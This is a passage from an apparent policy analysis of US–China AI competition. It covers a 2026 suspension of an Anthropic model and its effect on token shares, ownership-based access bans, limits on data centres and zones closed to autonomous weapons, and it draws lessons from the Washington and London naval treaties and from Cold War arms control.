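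The data are rough. The last two columns add up to only 95 to 97 per cent. If each week is rescaled to 100 per cent, the Chinese share rises by about 1.5 points after the week of the order. The zeros for Zhipu are also wrong, because its older model GLM-5.1 was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the total. Correcting them makes the rise in the Chinese share even smaller.

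The daily figures also suggest that the suspension did not send many users to Zhipu. If it had, use of GLM-5.1 should have risen as soon as Fable 5 became unavailable. Instead, GLM-5.1 processed 50 billion tokens on Monday, June 15, fewer than usual, and 231 billion on Tuesday, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. The new release explains that jump better than the suspension order does.

The order probably reduced Anthropic's growth. Its share had risen by 1.6 points in the week it launched Fable 5, even though the model was available for less than four days, and might have kept rising. Instead, its traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens that week to 5.63 trillion two weeks later, while total traffic grew. The later figure was still about a trillion tokens higher than in the week before the launch. Some of the lost business also stayed in the American bloc, since OpenAI's share rose by 1.6 points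 over the same two weeks.

Lindy, the best-known company to switch, did so to save money rather than because of the suspension. AI Central says that the start-up, which makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the suspension. Lindy itself says that it switched over May and June, cutting the cost of the traffic it moved by about 90 per cent. Its bill from Anthropic had been larger than its payroll, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

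By mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed seven Chinese models among the ten most used. Those seven accounted for about 72 per cent of the top ten's tokens, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first. Chinese models were still popular ten weeks after Fable 5 came back. Low prices are the most likely reason, but OpenRouter's data don't rule out that some companies had lost confidence in American supply.

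### What a share of tokens is worth

A bloc's share of tokens can differ widely from its share of spending. In Codesota's April figures, Chinese labs handled 52 per cent of tokens but received about 22 per cent of spending at current prices. Anthropic had 12 per cent of tokens and 46 per cent of spending, because it earned an average of $7.95 per million tokens while DeepSeek earned $0.30. OpenRouter's data also leave out purchases made directly from a model's developer, which is how many large companies buy American models.

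Even the 22 per cent overstates what reached China. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Lindy runs its copy on an American company's machines in the United States, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. The customer Anthropic lost became a customer of an American cloud company. DeepSeek gained a user and good publicity, but not necessarily any revenue.

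The savings can also be smaller than the difference in price per token. OpenRouter's data specialist told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less per token than the top American ones. But *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, or 2.6 times as many. GLM-5.2 would therefore cost slightly more than GPT-5.5 at a 60 per cent discount per token, and about three-quarters less at a 90 per cent discount. Compared with Opus 4.8, which uses 41,000 tokens, nearly the whole discount would remain.

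### Bans by ownership, and China's rules at home

Anthropic had imposed its own regional limit nine months before the order. It already refused to sell in China and some other countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by people or companies from those places, wherever they operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, while a Singaporean-owned company there kept it. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips similarly applies to companies based on who their parent company is.

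By cutting off Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic gave up revenue that one of its executives put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Those customers had to find another supplier, and Zhipu quickly offered them free tokens to move to GLM. Because most American developers did not serve China either, the limit sent customers directly to a rival. In return, Anthropic could hope for less distillation of its models. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation saves Chinese labs about 6.5 months, stopping even part of it would be worth much more to the American side than the lost sales. However, the ban did not stop the practice, as Chinese labs were still distilling American models in 2026.

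China also restricts AI services within its own borders. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on the content their services produce. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public, and they do not limit how large a model a developer may train or what it may sell abroad.

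The Chinese public loses most from this arrangement, since it has no lawful and easy access to the best American models. Chinese developers pay for compliance but get a large home market without their strongest competitors. American companies lose less than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China anyway. Since both China and the companies block access, there is no way to tell how many customers either company has lost through China's rules alone.

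### Data centres: limits that a bloc places on itself

Local opposition to data centres restricts only the bloc where it arises. Residents blocked or delayed about 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026, and a pause in Texas followed in August. Neither placed any requirement on China, and Washington got nothing in return, though it might have if it had offered the same restraint in a negotiation.

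Their effect on national compute is unknown. The 75 projects include some that opponents stopped and others they only delayed, and a developer who fails in one county or state can try another. The projects were worth $130 billion, a fifth of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026. But companies spread the cost of a data centre over several years, and some of the projects might never have been built anyway.

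The Institute for Progress's formula implies that if local opposition left the United States with a tenth less compute than it would otherwise have had, the American lead from compute would shrink by about half a month. A loss of a fifth would shrink it by about one month.

A pause does more damage where it closes sites that already have power, because replacements elsewhere may wait years for a grid connection. Companies might then build in partner countries, which would keep the compute within the US-led bloc but leave Washington dependent on host governments to protect it. China would benefit most if American projects were only delayed.

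### Zones closed to autonomous weapons

Proposals for military zones address a different danger, that two autonomous systems will react to each other in a way neither government intended. In 2021 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states could bar these systems from areas such as demilitarised zones, airliners' flight paths and disputed waters.

They also proposed an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet a rival's forces, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules let both sides stay in the area. The American and Chinese navies both accepted a code for unplanned encounters at sea in 2014, but it is voluntary and predates the spread of autonomous warships.

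No rival powers are known to have adopted a zone closed to autonomous military systems. The November 2026 understanding on human involvement covers who makes decisions, not where weapons may go. The effects of such a zone can therefore only be worked out from an example.

Suppose two countries each have 100 autonomous patrol boats and want to watch the same strait. One country's nearest base is 240 kilometres away and the other's is 2,400. Each boat travels at 40 kilometres an hour and spends 20 days at sea, then 10 in port.

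| | Near side | Far side |
|---|---|---|
| Journey from base to the strait | 6 hours | 60 hours |
| Days in the strait out of every 30 | 19.5 | 15 |
| Boats in the strait on an average day, without a zone | 65 | 50 |
| Boats in the strait, with a zone | 0 | 0 |
| Time to return from base if the agreement collapses | 6 hours | 60 hours |

On an ordinary day the near side gives up more boats, 65 against 50, and could fairly call that the larger sacrifice. If the agreement collapses, the near side can return in six hours and will then have the strait to itself for another 54. A government that fears a sudden crisis will care much more about those 54 hours than about the 15-boat difference.

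The two sides could agree to let boats wait at the edge of the zone. If the edge were 120 kilometres from the strait, both could return in three hours, but the far side would still have to pay for almost the same patrols and would no longer see what happened in the strait. Widening the zone to include the near side's ports would also even out the journey times, but the near side would then have to disarm on its own coast, which few governments would accept. The 1922 ban on new fortifications in the Pacific dealt with a similar problem, because a distant navy depends on its bases.

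The zone also leaves out crewed aircraft and missiles on shore, which the near side can use to cover the strait. If the far side relies on autonomous boats because it can't keep many crewed ships so far from home, it loses its main means of keeping up, while the near side loses one of several. In the Taiwan Strait, China would be the near side. The United States would be between the two columns as long as it could use bases in Japan, and in the right-hand column if it could not.

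Rules of conduct would distribute the burden differently. A minimum distance between vessels, for example, would mostly restrict whichever side uses large numbers of boats to crowd the other out. Near a coast, that is more likely to be the home side, so the far side should prefer rules of conduct to a closed zone.

### When users turn to the rival

Users can switch to the rival's models only if those models are good enough for the job. Chinese models were close enough for Lindy's emails, although the company kept Anthropic's Sonnet for harder tasks and for users who asked for it. A bank that needed the best available tool for finding flaws in its own software would have had more reason to wait for Fable 5.

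Many users will also stay with their bloc if it offers another model at a reasonable price. During the suspension, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic launched in late July, overtook Fable 5 in business spending, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in the Link mailing list's article. Lindy's chief executive said he would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices. Users would not have this choice if a limit removed every leading American model at once.

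How long users expect a limit to last may matter more than how long it actually lasts. Eighteen days is too short for most large companies to replace a supplier. But *The Undercut* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then spent its first 13 days in a preview that the government helped to arrange and that only about 20 organisations could use. A company that sees two such restrictions within a month has good reason to keep a Chinese model ready. An open-weight model suits this purpose because neither government can switch off a copy that the company runs itself. Foreign companies have more reason than American ones to keep such a backup, because the June order was aimed at them and affected Americans only by accident.

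Losing users weakens the side that imposed the limit when the lost income and influence are worth more than whatever the limit keeps from its rival. If a limit cost American labs a tenth of their revenue and they cut their compute in proportion, their lead would shrink by about half a month. That loss could be justified if the limit seriously reduced distillation, and unjustified if it withheld only abilities China already had. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the June order wasn't worth the losses it caused, though these were small because the government withdrew the order before many customers had time to leave.

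## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined two kinds of limit that proposals for AI usually treat separately. It set unequal ceilings on the large warships of five powers and stopped three of them from strengthening their bases in much of the Pacific. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its main rivals partly because the limit on bases would keep those rivals weak near Japan.

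### The terms

In November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington that month by listing the ships each country should scrap. The resulting treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), mainly limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The table gives its limits in thousands of tons.

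| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Later ceiling | Ceiling as a share of the American one | Ceiling on aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 501 | 525 | 100 per cent | 135 |
| British Empire | 580 | 525 | 100 per cent | 135 |
| Japan | 301 | 315 | 60 per cent | 81 |
| France | 218 | 175 | 33 per cent | 60 |
| Italy | 180 | 175 | 33 per cent | 60 |

The later ceilings give the well-known ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. They applied to replacement ships, so Britain could start above its ceiling and reach it by retiring old ships.

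The powers also agreed to a building holiday. With a few named exceptions, none could start a capital ship for ten years from November 1921. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, count 66 capital ships that the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled. Another count gives 70, with the United States making the largest immediate sacrifice at 30 ships, followed by Britain with 23 and Japan with 17.

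Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases in named Pacific territories. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, but Hawaii, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone were exempt. Britain accepted the freeze in Hong Kong and on its Pacific islands east of 110° east. Singapore, which lies west of that line, was exempt, as were Australia and New Zealand. Japan accepted the freeze in Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Ryukyus, but not in its home islands. All three governments could repair existing facilities in the restricted territories, but could not enlarge dockyards or coastal defences there.

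### Why Japan could accept fewer battleships

Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners expected to fight the US fleet in two halves, one from each ocean. With 70 per cent, Japan would outnumber the first half by 7 to 5, and with 60 per cent by only 6 to 5.

Cost gave Japan a reason to accept a lower ratio than it wanted. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) reports that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, had already decided that Japan could not afford its plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. During the talks he asked senior naval officials in Tokyo about the ratio the Americans had proposed. They replied that 70 per cent was essential, but that a successful conference was essential too, because Japan could not match the United States in a building race.

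According to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, published by the Japanese historical archive JACAR, Katō accepted the ratio in principle and then proposed the limit on bases. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, treats this exchange as the core of the treaty. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific without forward bases would arrive weaker, which improved Japan's chances in the battle that both countries expected in their war plans.

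A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fleet loses a share *c* of its fighting strength for every 1,000 nautical miles between its last fully equipped base and the battle, because it runs short of fuel and has nowhere to repair damaged ships. If the battle takes place off Manila, Japanese ships come about 1,500 miles from home. With American ships coming *d* thousand miles, Japan's strength as a share of America's is

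r = 0.6 × (1 − 1.5c)/(1 − dc).

The table assumes that *c* is 10 per cent. Strengths are in thousands of tons.

| Last full American base | Miles to the battle | American strength | Japanese strength | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manila | 0 | 525 | 268 | 51 per cent |
| Guam | 1,500 | 446 | 268 | 60 per cent |
| Hawaii | 4,800 | 273 | 268 | 98 per cent |

Article XIX moved the two countries from the first or second row of the table towards the third. If Japan had won its 70 per cent ratio but the United States had built a major base at Guam, Japan would have had only 70 per cent of American strength in this battle. The limit on bases helped Japan much more than the ten percentage points it gave up would have. This holds if a fleet loses more than about 4 per cent of its strength per 1,000 miles.

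Distance also protected the United States. A Japanese fleet that sailed 3,400 miles to Hawaii would arrive with the equivalent of 208,000 tons and face an American fleet of 525,000 tons. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy whom Costlow quotes, concluded that the treaty left neither navy able to conduct offensive operations. The American possessions in between, above all the Philippines, became hard to defend.

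Britain had to divide its ships among several seas. To match the whole Japanese fleet, it would have needed to send 315,000 tons, three-fifths of its ceiling, and it could not safely take that many ships from home waters. Singapore's exemption let Britain develop one large base within reach, but the base would be useful only if Britain sent ships there.

How much Japan gained also depends on what the United States would have done without the treaty. Congress was cutting the navy's budget and might never have paid for a major base at Guam. If so, the United States promised not to build something it was unlikely to build anyway, although the promise still protected Japan if Congress changed its mind.

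### What the Americans learned from Japanese cables

The American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, which the State Department and the Army jointly funded, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. According to the U.S. Army, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, including ones that revealed this limit. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the United States out-negotiated Japan because of this work.

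Dingman gives the cables less credit, writing that they confirmed what newspapers in Tokyo had already reported about the terms Japan would need. Hughes might therefore have held out for 60 per cent without them, though with less confidence. The intercepts helped the Americans avoid conceding more than necessary, but they still had to let Japan keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and accept the limit on bases in return for its agreement.

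Pushing a rival to the least it will accept can make an agreement harder to sustain. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior officer in the delegation and no relation of the minister, shouted that war with America had begun. He later led the naval faction that opposed the treaties. Compute negotiations might face the same problem if one side's intelligence services discovered the smallest share of chips the other would accept.

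### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty set no ceiling on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller ships, but Britain wanted many more cruisers than the others to protect its empire, and France insisted on a large submarine force. The powers settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and the guns on new ones to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

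*The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes the political theorist Hedley Bull, who found that within two years every signatory was building cruisers up to that limit. Asada judged that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and meant the ships as substitutes for battleships. By 1927 the cruiser race was causing serious friction between Britain and the United States, which had recently agreed on equal battle fleets.

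Designers also exploited the way the treaty measured ships. Its definition of displacement excluded fuel and reserve boiler water, so Britain used reserve water in the underwater protection of its *Nelson* class without adding to the ships' official displacement. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to displace less than 10,000 tons because the treaty did not count a ship that small as an aircraft carrier. Italy built cruisers well above the limit and misreported their size.

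A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to cap the smaller ships. The United States wanted to apply the battleship ratio to them, Britain wanted 70 cruisers, and Japan again wanted 70 per cent. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, none of the three governments prepared as well as the Americans had in 1921, and no leader staked much prestige on success.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 succeeded by setting different ratios of Japanese to American strength for different ships and dates. Japan got 69.75 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which both navies considered essential for a Pacific battle. The United States kept the final ratio it wanted, but made it acceptable to Japan by agreeing not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in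 1935, and its share would then decline but stay above 60 per cent in 1938.

A similar schedule might help in a compute agreement. If China refused a low permanent share, the United States could delay some of its own permitted growth so that China had a higher share in the early years. But the delay would also postpone the dispute over shares. The London treaty also extended the holiday on replacing battleships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The powers would have to renegotiate just as Japan's temporary advantage was shrinking.

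The compromise divided Tokyo. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overcome Katō Kanji's opposition. Hamaguchi secured final approval, but six weeks later a gunman shot him. Hamaguchi died of the wound months later.

### Why Japan left

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so Japan acted two days before the deadline for ending it at the close of 1936. Japan had already proposed a common upper limit for the three largest navies. The other powers kept refusing, and the Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on January 15, 1936.

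The Japanese government blamed the ratios. In a statement preserved in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, the Foreign Office said that treaties based on unequal armaments no longer kept Japan secure because ships, aircraft and other weapons had changed so much. The argument had some merit. Article XIX, the concession that had made the ratio tolerable, protected Japan only as long as distance weakened an American fleet, and it lost much of its value as the United States began to build submarines and carriers with much greater range. In the earlier calculation, with the ratio unchanged, cutting the loss per 1,000 miles from 10 to 5 per cent reduces Japanese strength off Manila from 98 to 73 per cent of American strength.

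This explains a Japanese demand for better terms more easily than a demand for equality. At a loss of 5 per cent, a ratio of about 80 per cent would have restored the original balance off Manila. A fleet as large as America's would have given Japan clear superiority there, which the United States was never likely to accept.

Domestic politics helps explain why Tokyo asked for so much. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among officers through the 1920s. After 1930, Katō Kanji's campaign drove treaty supporters out of influential posts. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, thinks the navy was rational to oppose limits it believed endangered the country, but that the government should have put diplomacy first. The government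 gave way because of faults in its relations with the armed forces that dated to the nineteenth century. In a book on the subject, Fatton adds that the navy convinced policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

Japan's aims had also changed. It had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so it had more reason to expect a clash with the other signatories. Maurer and Maurer argue that the Depression made the United States look unwilling to compete, so Japanese naval leaders stopped worrying about its enormous shipbuilding capacity.

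The last two accounts explain the timing better than unfairness does, because Japanese officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio since 1922 and the government still accepted it for twelve years. But that resentment gave the treaties' opponents a cause, and without it they would have found it harder to take over the navy.

Japan's official assurances at the end of the treaty period proved unreliable. Papers Past's *Naval Policy*, a January 1936 newspaper report, quotes a Japanese spokesman who did not expect a building race and denied that Japan meant to match Britain and the United States. Japan went on to build the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships in the world.

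### Who gained

Naval officers on every side thought their own country had lost. Gray quotes a study that found professional naval opinion unanimously against the treaty in all the signatory nations. The countries could not all have lost relative to one another, so the officers were probably comparing the fleets the treaty allowed with the fleets they had hoped to build.

Costlow writes that most historians think Japan gained the most. Katō Tomosaburō agreed, telling colleagues that the ratio benefited Japan because it limited two far stronger powers. An American naval assessment in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) suggests that less naval competition might save Japan from financial ruin or a premature war.

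Whether Japan gained depends on how many ships the United States would have built without a treaty. Japan would have fallen far below 60 per cent if Congress had paid for the full wartime programme, but might have risen above it if Congress had refused, as seemed likely in 1921. American shipbuilding under the treaties fits the second possibility better, because for years Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. But Congress could safely wait partly because the treaties also barred Japan from building more battleships.

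Costlow argues more broadly that arms control mostly formalises decisions that governments have already made. Since 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. Congress wanted to cut spending, and Katō wanted a way out of a plan Japan could not afford. On this view, the three governments would have done the same without the conference, which merely let them announce their decisions jointly.

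This explains why the agreement was possible, but the treaty also did more than the savings plans. A government that cut its fleet alone would have had to fear that its rivals would keep building. President Harding wanted to be able to threaten that the United States would do so if Britain and Japan refused to agree. The treaty also made the cuts hard to reverse, because each navy had to disable its surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. It also included a freeze on Pacific bases, which was not in any of the three savings plans.

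Costlow's own later argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that treaties only reflect politics. He says that hopes of further agreements discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming in the 1930s, which gave Japan an opportunity to attack. If so, the treaties changed what governments did, though in a way he disapproves of. In September 1941 a Japanese government document warned that American naval strength would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, leaving Japan to surrender without a fight. A country that expects to fall behind after a limit ends may act while it is still strong.

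It is less clear that the treaties themselves delayed American rearmament. Maurer and Maurer say that President Roosevelt held back, hoping to draw Japan into new talks, and ordered a massive fleet only in the late 1930s. But Dingman says that Roosevelt began to strengthen the navy almost as soon as he took office in 1933 and soon won approval for more than a hundred ships.

The historian Samuel Eliot Morison condemned the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Dingman reports that present-day historians view them more favourably and generally agree that they reduced spending and improved relations but did not end naval competition. The limits may have helped the United States in the long run. Without fortified islands, US admirals had to develop carriers, submarines and new ways to supply a fleet at sea, while Japan spent heavily on battleships for a single decisive battle.

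### Which features carry over to compute

American leverage in 1921 came more from the ability to build a bigger fleet than from the existing one. The American lead in chip production gives Washington a similar advantage. American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whereas Harding was threatening to build ships that Congress had not agreed to fund. Studies of many agreements can test whether stronger states usually accept limits when they have such an advantage. The naval case suggests that the follower is most likely to accept second place while it believes that the leader can and will extend its lead.

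Competition would probably shift in the same way. A ceiling on each training run would encourage developers to train many models just below it, as navies built cruisers at the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. A limit on pre-training alone would push more work into post-training. Rules for counting operations would also need to be drafted more carefully than the treaty's rules on boiler water.

The Pacific clause, Article XIX, is harder to copy. A fleet grew weaker as it moved away from its bases, but a model hosted in Virginia can answer a user in Manila almost as well as a model hosted in Guam. A ban on American data centres near China would therefore do little to compensate China for a smaller share of compute. A similar offset would have to cover forces whose effectiveness depends on their distance from base, such as autonomous boats and the ports that serve them, or offer China something else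 it values.

Battleships were also far easier to count than AI chips. The treaty named the 70 capital ships that the five powers could initially keep, and anyone could see a new one under construction. Even so, Italy understated the size of its ships, and Maurer and Maurer say that Japan tried to conceal its new capital ships in the late 1930s. A compute treaty would have to track hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary-looking buildings and determine what they were being used for. Missile ceilings in the Cold War raised some of the same problems.

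Fleets changed slowly. The treaty let a navy replace a capital ship after 20 years and begin building its successor three years before that, so the negotiators evidently expected construction to take about three years. A rival that noticed the work would have had time to respond. Chips that serve customers can be switched to training much faster than a navy could build a ship, which leaves a rival less time to respond. Newer chips also do far more work than the ones they replace, so a replacement rule would have to be based on computing power rather than the number of chips.

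The battleship ratio fixed most of what mattered in a fleet action, because Japan could not gain a battleship by studying an American one. Chinese labs, however, can gain capability by distilling American models. A 5:3 ratio in compute would therefore only partly determine the gap between the two sides' models, and American negotiators might also ask for limits on copying.

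## Cold War limits on missiles and armies

In 1972 the United States accepted a lower ceiling than its rival, as Japan had fifty years earlier, in an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep 38 per cent more nuclear missile launchers. Later treaties dealt with unequal positions in other ways. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated one class of missile on both sides. A 1990 treaty set equal limits on tanks and artillery for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which required much deeper cuts from the Warsaw Pact. Talks on troops in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without agreement.

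### What SALT I left uncounted

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped launchers on submarines. Its text gives no totals for ICBMs, but the commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) does.

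| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each extra submarine launcher had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea, so using the submarine allowance would not raise either total.

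The agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972, according to an American intelligence estimate reposted by The Black Vault. The United States had several hundred bombers, which partly offset the Soviet lead in missiles. It would have needed about 840 to match the Soviet total of missiles and bombers.

The number of warheads on each missile mattered more. In 1970 the United States began deploying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The Soviet Union had none on its ICBMs until 1974 or on its submarine missiles until 1979 (Cameron 2025, *Negotiating Primacy*). The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. Those 1,046 launchers could carry some 6,600 warheads,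 nearly three times the number of launchers the Soviet Union was allowed.

Moscow had also wanted to count American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing paper for President Nixon, explains that Moscow could drop this demand in 1971 because the limits on offensive weapons would be partial and temporary. The paper also records how the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, justified the higher Soviet ceiling on missile submarines. He counted nine British and French submarines with the American 41, for a total of 50 against the Soviet 62, and implied that scrapping old ICBMs would make up the difference.

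The Americans accepted Brezhnev's number but not his reason for it, because they did not want to bargain over their allies' forces. Both governments could therefore agree to the same figure and explain it differently at home. The disagreement resurfaced at once when the Soviet Union declared that it could build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the United States rejected the claim.

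### Why the United States signed

In a secret cable of May 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told colleagues how to defend these numbers. He wrote that the agreement stopped nothing the United States had planned, but that it prevented the Soviet Union from adding to its largest missiles, the SS-9s, and kept its submarine fleet about 25 boats smaller than it could otherwise have been.

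The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* reports that the Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year during the talks, while the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967. The last row below assumes the Soviet rate continued for five years.

| | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs for each American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the talks began | 1,054 | About 1,000 | 0.9 |
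| Under the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1.5 |
| In 1977, without a freeze | 1,054 | About 2,600 | 2.5 |

Supporters compared the second row with the third, while critics compared the second with the first. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the defence analyst William Van Cleave objected that the case for the agreement relied on presumed future levels and purposely ignored those at the start of the talks. The critics' comparison shows how much ground the United States had lost, but the agreement could not have caused that loss because it happened before the agreement was signed.

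The forecast was uncertain too. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an unofficial copy of what appear to be government talking points, grants that the Soviets perhaps never meant to exceed their present numbers. If so, the freeze gained the United States little, but the United States hardly lost anything either, because it was not adding launchers and any further Soviet building would have widened the gap. Under a freeze on chips today, the United States would be in the opposite position, because it leads and is also adding the most.

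The five-year term also suited Washington. Its next missile submarine, later named Trident, could not be ready before 1978 or 1979, so the agreement restrained the Soviet Union during years when the United States had nothing new to deploy. China might similarly accept a short freeze on compute if it expected its own chip factories to reach large-scale production soon after the freeze ended.

### Why the Senate demanded equal numbers

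Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, complained that the agreement fixed the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in payload, the weight its missiles could carry. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that did not set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on September 14, 1972, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

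Jackson's definition of equality changed during the debate, as his statements collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) show. At one point he asked for equal numbers of land- and sea-based missiles, at another for equal numbers of launchers adjusted for payload, and in September for equality across ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers. The choice of definition mattered because counting bombers helped the United States and counting payload helped the Soviet Union.

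The Nixon administration backed the amendment while the Pentagon pursued a different goal. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) noted that a Pentagon spokesman was recommending technological superiority because the agreements ruled out numerical superiority. The United States was asking for equality in areas where it was behind while keeping its lead in others. *Public Law 92-448* (1972), the resolution that approved the Interim Agreement, meanwhile quoted a joint American and Soviet pledge that efforts to gain unilateral advantage were inconsistent with peaceful relations.

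Jackson's argument was better than the shifting definitions suggest. He said that nobody could freeze technology, so a technological lead could not make up for smaller numbers in a permanent treaty. The American lead in warheads would last only until the Soviet Union learned to make MIRVs, but the treaty would preserve the Soviet lead in launchers. Soviet MIRVs arrived two years later, on missiles large enough to carry many of them.

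In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the equal limits the Senate had asked for. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. According to a press briefing in the Ford Library Museum's collection, the Soviet Union received no compensation for American aircraft based near its borders. Moscow had given up its higher ceiling and its claim that those aircraft justified one. Despite the equal totals, critics of the resulting 1979 treaty, SALT II, objected to the payload of Soviet missiles, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

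### A worldwide zero in place of a European limit

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate.

President Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side should have land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed in return for missiles the Soviet Union already had, and Moscow refused. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes. Eliminating both sides' missiles would now benefit Moscow, because it would remove a threat to the Soviet homeland in exchange for weapons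 that threatened only America's allies.

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on a regional limit at Reykjavik in October 1986. Neither side would have kept any intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Each could have kept 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, the Soviet Union in Asia and the United States on its own soil. At three warheads per missile, the Soviet Union would have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia, down from about 170.

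Gorbachev could have moved those missiles back across the Soviet Union without anyone's permission. A train averaging 30 kilometres an hour covers 4,000 kilometres in under six days, and an SS-20 could reach parts of Western Europe even from western Siberia. The United States could have flown its missiles back nearly as fast, but it would have needed permission from the host countries, whose governments had faced huge protests the first time.

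Asian governments objected to a ban confined to Europe because it would have left missiles in range of Japan and China. Japan pressed Washington for a worldwide ban.

A complete ban would also be easier for inspectors to check. If each side could keep 33 missiles, it could also keep crews, spare parts and test flights, and an inspector who saw a missile would have to work out whether it was over the limit, whereas under a ban any missile would be a violation. Gorbachev gave up the remaining 100 warheads in July 1987, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December.

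The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To reach the same limit of zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The ban did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was strong, or British and French nuclear forces, which Moscow had tried for years to include.

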